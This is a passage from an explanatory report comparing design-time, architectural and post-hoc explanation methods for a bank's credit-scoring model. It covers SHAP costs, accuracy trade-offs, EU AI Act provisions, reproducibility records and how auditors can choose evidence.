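Neural networks lack this shortcut, so a bank may prepare an explainer in advance. It can train a tree ensemble to imitate the network and explain the imitation with TreeSHAP, or train a second network to predict the attributions directly. For the second network, calculating 50,000 explanations as training examples at 2 seconds each would take about 28 hours, but each later explanation might take a fraction of a millisecond. Both options rely on a substitute model that may be wrong about a particular applicant, and the bank must retrain it whenever the loan model changes. The bank should check a sample of the fast explanations against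 slow ones and use the slow method for disputed refusals.

### Measured running times

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, timed several ways of explaining an image classifier. Their own method divides the image into shapes, such as circles and elongated regions, and uses Kernel SHAP to score each shape. The times are averages over three networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs:

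| Method | What it scores | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Regions, using the network's internal values | 0.02 |
| MorphoSHAP | Shapes | 0.13 |
| SHAP-BPT | Regions arranged in a tree | 0.29 |
| Kernel SHAP | Patches of similar pixels | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | Single pixels | 1.64 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues used 1,024 sampled groups for every method that hides parts of the image, but they do not state the hardware, so the ratios between the methods' running times are more useful than the times themselves. Even the ratios depend on the network. Kernel SHAP took 0.42 seconds on one network and 1.35 seconds on another. Grad-CAM was the fastest method but cannot run on a sealed model.

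In a test on 200 images, raising the number of sampled groups from 256 to 4,096 left both quality scores unchanged to three decimal places. The running time, which included calculating those scores, rose from 2.04 to 4.64 seconds. A bank should run a similar test before it increases the number of samples.

Timings for models with built-in explanations are harder to interpret, because the explanation and the prediction share their computation. Wang, Cheng and Suo (2025), in *A Self-Explainable Model of Long Time Series*, built EXCAP, which splits a long recording, such as a brain scan, into segments and bases both its prediction and its explanation on them. They measured the time and peak memory needed for a batch of 64 recordings on a single RTX 3090 graphics card:

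| Model | Milliseconds per batch | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 195.6 | 7.9 |
| TimeX++, a rival explanation method | 58.7 | 3.8 |
| EXCAP | 42.3 | 3.1 |

EXCAP needs about 0.7 milliseconds per recording, which suggests that a built-in explanation can take little computing time. But its developers say the full explanation pipeline adds overhead, which the 42.3 milliseconds may not include. They suggest switching some of the explanation modules off in live use and on for an audit. A bank that did this would produce those explanations only on demand, much as with a post-hoc method, and would need to show that switching the modules on doesn't change the predictions.

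### Does a readable model predict worse?

Bin Tareaf and colleagues provide a controlled comparison in their study of past heart attacks. They trained ten types of model on the same survey data, with five random divisions into training, validation and test groups. They first removed two inputs, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which could be consequences of the heart attack the models were supposed to detect. Those two inputs had raised every model's AUC by about 0.05. With the remaining 37 inputs, six of the models scored as follows:

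| Model | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Glass-box additive model | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | Tree ensemble | 0.8430 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Neural network | 0.8432 |
| CatBoost | Tree ensemble | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | Large network pretrained on tables | 0.8440 |

The glass-box model was at most 0.001 behind. It was non-inferior to all nine alternatives within a margin of 0.005, which the researchers fixed before computing the results. They recorded the plan in version-controlled files, but not in an outside registry. Even logistic regression came within 0.0035 of the best model on this dataset, so complexity had little room to help. A loan model that depends on many interactions between inputs could lose more.

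Evidence from other datasets also shows no general penalty. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review of 143 papers covering 430 datasets, found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, but their advantage narrowed over time. These results are for tabular data, and Steerling's developers did not measure the penalty for their language model at full size.

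The same design can also lower performance on one task and raise it on another. EXCAP's training includes terms that push the important segments and the background apart. Removing those terms raised EXCAP's AUC on seizure detection from 0.9916 to 0.9974, but it made forecasts of electricity transformer temperature worse, increasing the mean squared error from 0.2475 to 0.2765. A bank therefore has to measure the effect on its own loans.

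The choice of model also affects how long post-hoc explanations take to compute. In the heart study, the glass-box model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. TabICL took 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics card, or about 13 milliseconds per person, because it uses its 265,240 training examples when it makes predictions. The researchers ran it with default settings, so a specialist could probably speed it up. At 13 milliseconds per run, the 200,000 model runs in the earlier SHAP example would take more than 40 minutes for each decision. The developers of the financial recommender with seven experts dropped SHAP partly because of serving costs, and that objection is much stronger when the model is slow.

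### Changing a model already in use

Unlike running SHAP, replacing the tree ensemble with an additive model would change some of the bank's decisions, even if both models had the same AUC. If 2% of decisions differed, 20,000 people in every million would get a different decision.

Under the AI Act, some changes of this kind require a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires one after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the assessment themselves, so the bank would have to repeat the work but would not have to wait for an outside body.

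Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after launch are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A bank that retrains every spring on newer loans would be in a stronger position if its original documentation set out the schedule, the data and the tests that each new version must pass. A switch from trees to an additive model would be much harder to present as planned, and it could also end the Act's exemption for systems already in service.

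American law has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This makes retraining cheaper, but only for changes the manufacturer anticipated.

These rules favour post-hoc methods for a model that is already in use. Before launch, a bank has no existing approval to lose, and it may choose a readable model to avoid a long approval process. Evite and colleagues cite earlier research in which financial organisations worried that more complex models would trigger such processes with their supervisors. A post-hoc method can still lead to a modification. If SHAP reveals that the loan model relies on a faulty input, the bank has to repair the model and validate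 the repair.

Glass-box models make some repairs possible without retraining. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' model detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's at the threshold they chose. They weakened or removed the terms that involved sex, then adjusted the baseline for each group. Across the five divisions of the data, the average gap fell from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0, while the share of healthy people whom the model correctly cleared fell from 67.9% to 66.4%. Their software logs each edit and lets anyone reverse it. Such an edit is still a model modification because it changes who gets flagged, but validators can see exactly which terms changed. Separate thresholds for women and men closed the gap about as well and would also work on a black box.

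### Records that make an explanation repeatable

To reproduce the explanation it gave a refused applicant last January, the bank needs more than the old model:

| What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model version, including any edits | The model retrained in spring gives her a different estimate |
| Her data as they stood in January | A later correction to her file changes the result |
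| The background data | SHAP compares her with a different average |
| The method and software version | An update changes how the program calculates the scores |
| The settings and random seed | A new sample of groups reverses two close reasons |
| The explanation she received | Nobody can tell whether the repeated result matches it |

The calculation can depend on the software version, which is easy to overlook. XGBoost has adopted the method from *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, which replaces the old TreeSHAP calculation starting with the release after version 3.2.0. The command stays the same, so a bank could switch methods through a routine update without changing its own code. The two methods should give almost identical results, but an auditor who finds a small discrepancy will want to know its cause.

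The choice of background data can affect how well an explanation scores. MorphoSHAP normally fills hidden parts of an image with grey. When Prabhakaran and colleagues used black instead, the score for how quickly the most important shapes restored the prediction fell from 0.875 to 0.786. For a loan model, the background rows are other people's files, so the bank also needs a lawful reason to keep them.

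*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general design for software that produces explanations and assigns most of these records to specific parts of the system. One part supplies numbered versions of the model. A second computes explanations. A third stores the input data, the reference data and past explanations, along with details of how the system produced them. A fourth handles what users see, and a fifth controls access and keeps the audit log. The aim is to be able to reconstruct exactly which model, data and configuration produced an old explanation. The design does not mention random seeds, so a bank that uses a sampling method should add them to the configuration.

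Stored explanations can also save computing time. Labarta and colleagues cite research finding that people lose their train of thought if a system takes longer than about a second to respond, and the 2-second SHAP calculation would exceed that limit. Their demonstration system, which explains image models, does the slow computation in advance and answers users from stored results. They have tried the design only in this system and have not measured its performance under realistic load.

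Explanations take little space to store. One with twenty scores at 8 bytes each takes up 160 bytes, so a million fit in 160 megabytes. But a stored explanation proves only what the bank told the applicant. To check whether the explanation was right, the auditor has to run the procedure again, which also requires the other records.

To check a decision made by an additive model, an auditor needs only the curves, any edits and the applicant's data. To check a design file, the auditor needs a set of comparisons that can be rerun. Bin Tareaf and colleagues label every result with its model, random seed and division of the data, and add it to a file in which earlier entries cannot be changed. Their program generates every table from that file, so nobody copies a number by hand.

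A bank can test its records before an auditor does. Each quarter, an employee who did not build the system could pick ten old refusals and try to reproduce their explanations. If a reproduced explanation differs from the original, the bank can look for the missing setting while the people who chose it still work there.

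## How published comparisons rank the approaches, and how an auditor can choose

A bank can reproduce an old explanation perfectly even if the method it chose cannot answer the auditor's question. Several researchers have scored methods side by side to help with that choice. Sovrano and colleagues scored ten post-hoc methods against the AI Act's explanation duties, one provision at a time.

### Ten post-hoc methods scored against the AI Act

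Sovrano and colleagues started from 30 surveys that together cover more than 100 explanation methods, and focused on those that at least ten surveys cite. Their ten methods include SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and individual conditional expectation curves. The other six are:

- **Surrogate decision tree:** a readable tree that imitates the model's outputs.
- **RuleFit:** an imitation made of rules from many trees, combined with a weighted sum.
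- **RuleSHAP:** a version of RuleFit that uses SHAP values to make its rules more faithful.
- **Anchors:** a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same decision, such as "three or more missed payments and a debt above 20,000".
- **CEM:** the few features whose presence or absence is enough to produce the decision.
- **DiCE:** a set of counterfactuals that differ from one another.

Each method got a rating from 1 to 5 on seven properties. The first two columns below concern robustness (which includes stability), the next three faithfulness, and the last two the complexity of the explanation:

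| Method | Stable | Hard to manipulate | Only real influences | No influence missed | Complete | Detailed | Few inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| RuleSHAP | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| RuleFit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Surrogate tree | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Individual curves | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
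| Partial dependence | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| DiCE | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| CEM | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Anchors | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A legal expert on the team then read the Act to decide which properties each provision requires. The score of method $a$ for provision $r$ is

$$S(a,r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}_r|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{R}_r} \frac{\sum_{s} \lambda_s \cdot \text{rating}(a,s)/5}{\sum_{s} \lambda_s}$$

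where $\mathcal{R}_r$ is the set of property groups (faithfulness, robustness, complexity) that the provision requires, and $s$ runs over the required properties within a group. The weight $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a desirable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement.

For Article 86, the refused applicant's right to an explanation, SHAP's score works out as follows:

1. Faithfulness counts "only real influences" and "no influence missed", both mandatory: (5 + 5)/10 = 1.00.
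2. Robustness counts stability fully and resistance to manipulation by half: (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8)/1.5 = 0.80.
3. Complexity counts only the number of inputs, because an applicant needs a short answer: 3/5 = 0.60.
4. The average of the three is 0.80.

A filter also checks whether a method fits the provision's scope and timing. Article 11 and Annex IV call for a description of the whole model that does not depend on any particular decision. LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE explain only a case that the model has already scored, so the filter excludes them. Article 86 concerns one past decision, so the filter excludes partial dependence, which averages over everyone. SHAP passes for every provision because it can explain one decision or summarise many. The top three are:

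| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 (affected person) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14 (deployer and overseers) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV (documentation) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence, 0.70 |

Recalculating the scores without the filter leaves all three rankings unchanged. Partial dependence would get 0.58 for Article 86, and CEM, the best of the methods excluded from Article 11, would get 0.63 for Article 11. The filter is still useful as an audit rule because it stops a bank from filing one applicant's LIME chart as a description of its model. CEM and DiCE tie with RuleSHAP at 0.67 for Article 86, so third place in that ranking means little.

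The ratings are expert opinions. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then reviewed the literature and changed every estimate. They consider the ratings meaningful only relative to the other methods in the set and do not treat a high score as proof of compliance. They found that raising or lowering the legal weights by 0.2 did not change the rankings, but they report no such check for the ratings, which matter more. If SHAP got one point less on each of its two faithfulness ratings and its two robustness ratings, its score for Article 86 would fall from 0.80 to 0.67, putting it just behind Anchors.

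Such a reduction would be reasonable for some uses of SHAP. The top ratings for faithfulness apply to exact values. In the heart study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, Kernel SHAP with few samples was well short of exact, though still better than LIME. The 4 for resistance to manipulation is also debatable. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) cites experiments in which Slack and coauthors built models that made biased predictions while SHAP gave them harmless-looking explanations.

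The largest gap in Sovrano and colleagues' comparison is that it omits glass-box models used as predictors, as well as design files, which are not explanation methods in their sense. SHAP's first place for Annex IV therefore does not make it better documentation than a record of design reasons. Much of the annex requires such a record, and none of the ten methods can explain a design choice such as the bank's preference for 400 trees over 50.

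### Do good ratings help the people who read the explanations?

A third of the Article 86 score depends on how few inputs an explanation contains, on the reasonable assumption that people find short explanations clearer. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested such assumptions using 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

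The study compared eight versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in unknown inputs. For example, one uses zeros and another draws values from similar cases. Participants saw the same kind of chart for every version and did not know which version had produced it. For some cases, they saw no explanation. They decided whether each case was risky and recorded how confident they were. When they saw an explanation, they also recorded whether it was clear.

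None of the eight versions was best on every technical measure. Versions that concentrated the scores on a few inputs tended to have scores that changed more when the input changed slightly. Measures such as sparsity and faithfulness did not reliably predict which explanations people found clear. Participants made no more accurate decisions with any of the eight versions than with no explanation, but explanations made them more confident.

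These results suggest that showing SHAP charts to a bank's loan officers may make them more confident in wrong decisions. The results matter less to an auditor who wants to know what the model computed, because an explanation can be accurate evidence about a model without improving anyone's judgment of a case. But they do mean that a bank should not cite a high faithfulness score as evidence that its staff or customers understand the explanations.

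### Tables drawn by the inventor of a method

Pathak's TRACE scheme tracks how many of a system's decisions have an adequate explanation. Pathak compares it in a table with SHAP, LIME, two other attribution methods, model-monitoring software and corporate policies on responsible AI. TRACE gets a tick for at least eleven of the twelve capabilities listed, and SHAP for three. Seven of the twelve describe functions of TRACE's own components, such as forecasting when too many explanations will fall below the required standard, so any rival built for another purpose would fail on those seven.

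The ticks in Pathak's table do not come from tests. One is clearly wrong. The table lists integrated gradients as working on any type of model, but the method needs the slopes of the model's output, which a tree ensemble does not usefully provide. Pathak also gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement for Article 13, although the EU had already postponed it. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, reports the postponement correctly but uses a similar table, which lists a limitation for Canada beside each of five international frameworks. Etemad proposes a framework to fill those gaps but demonstrates it only in illustrative scenarios.

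TRACE does have a case study behind it, of a system that checks 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud. Pathak scores each explanation with

$$Q = 0.5\,C + 0.3\,A + 0.2\,T$$

where $C$ measures how much of the prediction the top inputs account for, $A$ is the agreement between the SHAP and LIME rankings (Kendall's tau), and $T$ measures whether similar decisions keep getting similar explanations. On the day of an audit, 23% of decisions fell below the required quality. Among transactions above $10,000, the figure was 62%.

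An auditor can borrow that comparison's idea of checking explanations separately for high-stakes decisions. The formula is less useful, because it gives a correct explanation a lower score when LIME is wrong. Suppose SHAP is exactly right and scores 1 on $C$ and $T$, but its agreement with LIME is only 0.63, about the level LIME reached against the true ranking in the heart study. The total is 0.5 + 0.189 + 0.2 = 0.889, below Pathak's threshold of 0.90 for large transactions.

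Pathak also reports that the problem was predictable six months ahead from a straight line that rose 0.8 percentage points a week and reached the 25% limit in week 50. That line would have started at −15%, but a share of decisions can't be negative.

Comparisons based on measurement can be selective too. Wang and colleagues report that EXCAP, their self-explaining model for long recordings, runs faster and uses less memory than the other methods in their table of running times. They argue that its design avoids weaknesses of SHAP and integrated gradients, but the table includes neither. Diederich argues that a built-in structure lets an auditor verify a whole model, whereas post-hoc methods require sampling predictions one by one. This is true of an additive model's curves but much less true of the attention patterns that Diederich's own method constrains, because an attention weight does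 not determine its effect on the output.

Some proponents qualify their claims more carefully. Madsen and colleagues, who built the language model Steerling, accept that post-hoc methods can work in principle but object that ordinary training does not guarantee the conditions these methods need. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* includes a guide for practitioners that lists a limitation for each method it recommends. For an auditor who can only query a model, the guide recommends a SHAP-based fairness test but warns that the test cannot detect "fairwashing", in which a company makes an unfair model look fair.

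None of these tables has a row for capacity mismatch or domain priors. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, with a list of 17 properties that includes "coherence", meaning agreement between an explanation and what people already believe. The paper lists coherence separately from correctness, and the two can conflict. An accurate explanation of the pneumonia model would show that it treats asthma as lowering the risk of death. That explanation would score badly on coherence because it contradicts medical knowledge, but the contradiction is what alerted the doctors. A bank that chose its explanation method for coherence might therefore pick one that hides this kind of fault.

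### What lawyers and regulators advise

Fresz and colleagues asked what explanations European and German law require in several settings. A company director who relies on a model has to check that its recommendation is plausible, a loan applicant wants grounds to question a refusal, and product safety law concerns the whole model. Each setting calls for different properties, and they conclude that current methods do not fully meet any setting's requirements, especially on correctness and on stating how certain an explanation is. They suggest using several methods as a check, but note that there is no established way to resolve disagreements between them.

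Two years later, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber published a systematic review of research on the EU right to explanation. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), they found that the literature meant to connect the law with explainable AI mostly fails to do so. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) goes further and argues that in consumer settings such as credit scoring, only "justifiable AI" can fulfil the right. On that view, a technical account of how the model reached 11% does not fulfil the refused applicant's right to explanation.

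The difference is important because she has a further right under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which the blog post says applies from 20 November 2026. When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, for a person to intervene, and for a review of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one does not require the decision to be based solely on automated processing.

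An applicant who asks a bank to review its refusal needs evidence that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can reveal errors in similar cases but don't provide sufficient grounds for overturning the decision in her case. Suppose a counterfactual search finds that the bank would have approved her with four missed payments instead of three. Since more missed payments should never lower the estimated risk, the model must be wrong about at least one of the two cases. But the mistake could be the low risk estimate for four missed payments, in which case the refusal was right.

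The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations on which model to choose in the first place. The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* classes random forests, other ensembles, neural networks and support vector machines as broadly "black box", and eleven simpler techniques, including additive models, as broadly interpretable. Its advice depends on the data:

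- For social or demographic data, such as an applicant's employment and payment history, organisations should prioritise an interpretable model, because of the risk of discrimination.
- For biological or physical data, a more complex model may be appropriate, for example to predict protein structures.
- For unconventional data, such as a phone's location, organisations should use an interpretable model and record what each input is supposed to indicate about the person.

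The ICO accepts a black box only if the organisation has considered its risks in advance and has explanation tools that suit the use. It also recommends that the organisation record how it chose the model and ask any vendor the same questions. Under this guidance, the fictional bank should have started with something like an additive model, and would need to document its reasons for using a tree ensemble.

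The ICO also describes banks and insurers that make decisions with an interpretable model and train an opaque "challenger" on the same data for comparison. The fictional bank could make decisions with an additive model, use its tree ensemble as the challenger, and put the result in its design file.

### The three approaches side by side

The approaches overlap in practice. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of how teams build and run machine-learning systems, covers explainability in data handling and model development as well as deployment. A developer can run SHAP on a candidate model, find a faulty input and record the repair, and the post-hoc result then becomes part of the design file. With that qualification, the approaches compare as follows:

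| | Design-time | Architectural | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Before launch. Nobody can recover reasons that went unrecorded. | The bank chooses it before training, and each decision then comes with an explanation. | Any time, as long as the model and the data still exist. |
| **Scope** | Global. It contains little about one refusal. | Local and global for a readable model. Concept scores alone are local. | Local or global, depending on the method. |
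| **Model modification** | None for the record itself. Declared constraints change the training. | A new model, if the existing one is opaque. | None, unless the explanation reveals a fault that needs repair. |
| **Cost** | Developers' time and the training of rival models. | Development and validation. The loss of accuracy can be tiny for tabular data and large for a strict concept bottleneck. | Low at first. It grows with the number of explanations and the model's running time. |
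| **Capacity mismatch** | The strongest evidence, from learning curves and retrained smaller models. | Odd curves can hint at overfitting, but a readable model can still be the wrong size. | Attributions can't show surplus capacity. Measures that use outcomes can show its effects. |
| **Domain priors** | The bank can declare an assumption and test it. Its truth needs outside evidence. | A readable curve shows exactly what the model learned. A person has to notice the fault. | Can point to a suspicious input, but averages may hide the pattern. |
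| **Reproducibility** | Good if the bank keeps the data, code and full logs. | Good if it keeps the model version, any edits and the applicant's data. | Also needs the background data, settings, software version and any random seed. |

No column is best in every row, so the choice depends on what the auditor is asking.

### From the audit question to the evidence

An auditor can choose in four steps:

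1. **Name the question.** "Is the model explainable?" is too vague to check. "Would this applicant have got the loan with one missed payment?" has a definite answer.
2. **Check the access.** Find out whether the bank can query the model, read its internal parts, retrain it, and retrieve old versions and data.
3. **Pick an approach that can answer the question with that access.** If none can, report the question as unanswered, and do not accept a chart that answers a different one.
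4. **Test the explanation.** Use a test that could show this particular answer to be wrong.

For the questions that arise most often with a loan model, the steps lead to the following evidence:

| Question | Suitable evidence | Access needed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse her? | A single change to her file, the terms of an additive model, or SHAP with a small error | Her data and the ability to query the model | Run the changed file, or repeat SHAP and see whether the order of reasons holds |
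| How does the model behave overall? | The curves of an additive model, or partial dependence with individual curves | Queries and a representative sample of applicants | Check the pattern on applicants outside the sample |
| Does the model follow an assumption? | A constraint enforced in training, or a readable curve | The training settings or the model's structure | Search for files that break the rule |
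| Is the model the right size? | Learning curves and retrained smaller models | Training data and code | Repeat with new seeds and a tolerated loss set beforehand |
| Why did the bank choose this model? | A dated design file | The developers' records | Rerun one of the comparisons |
| Can the bank reproduce an old explanation? | The stored model, data and settings | The archive | Reproduce it and compare |

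### When the bank built the model

Suppose the bank developed its 400-tree ensemble itself and still has the data, the code and last January's version. To explain the refusal, it can rerun that version with one missed payment instead of three, and the auditor can repeat the check. If the applicant also wants the main reasons, the bank can calculate exact values with TreeSHAP and the stored background data. It should then check that the order of the reasons stays the same when it uses a different sample of past applicants as background.

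If she asks for a review because she thinks the refusal was wrong, more attributions will not help. A reviewer should first check her records for errors, such as someone else's missed payment, which would be a reason to score her again.

An auditor needs the design file to judge whether the ensemble is too large. In the earlier example, the 50-tree model passes if the bank tolerates a loss of 0.010 in AUC. If the bank set that limit in advance and promised to use the smaller model if it passed, an auditor who finds the 400-tree model in use can tell from the file that the bank broke its own rule, which no explanation of the finished model could reveal.

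If the bank never wrote a design file, it can still compare the two models, but the comparison will show only whether the large ensemble is justified now.

### When a vendor built the model

A bank that buys a model may only be able to send in a file and receive an estimate. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot and Ana Jankov observe that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), criticises technology companies' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations are less well placed to identify risks.

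The number of queries affects the choice of method. Exact SHAP values for fourteen inputs require 16,384 groups of inputs. With 100 background applicants, the bank would have to send 1,638,400 files to explain one refusal, which would cost more than €16,000 at one cent per query. Checking what would have happened with one missed payment takes a single query. The bank can therefore give every refused applicant the result of such a check and keep sampled SHAP values, with their margin of error, for a few disputed cases.

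Queries can also test an assumption, within limits. To check that fewer missed payments never raise the estimate, the bank draws past applicants at random from those with at least one missed payment, removes one from each file and compares the two estimates. If a share $p$ of such files breaks the rule, the chance of finding no violation among $n$ files is

$$(1-p)^n$$

This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. If 3,000 files show no violation, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of similar applicants are affected. Among a million such applicants, that could still be almost 1,000 people. A constraint enforced in training would cover every applicant.

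What the bank can find out depends largely on the contract, which should give the bank and its auditors:

- the vendor's test results and reasons for the design
- permission to send altered files
- notice of every change to the model
- access to old versions for as long as an applicant can challenge a decision

The bank can itself check the promise about changes. It prepares 200 realistic fictional applications, sends them to the vendor every month and stores the estimates. If the same applications get different estimates in May and June, the vendor has changed the model or something that feeds into it, and the bank may no longer be able to reproduce the explanations it gave in May.

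A vendor may refuse all of these terms, including permission to send altered files. The bank then could not tell a refused applicant how a change in her data would have affected the result, and an auditor could not check any reason the bank gave her. With an additive model trained on its own loans, the bank could answer both the applicant and the auditor, though the vendor's model might rank borrowers slightly better.
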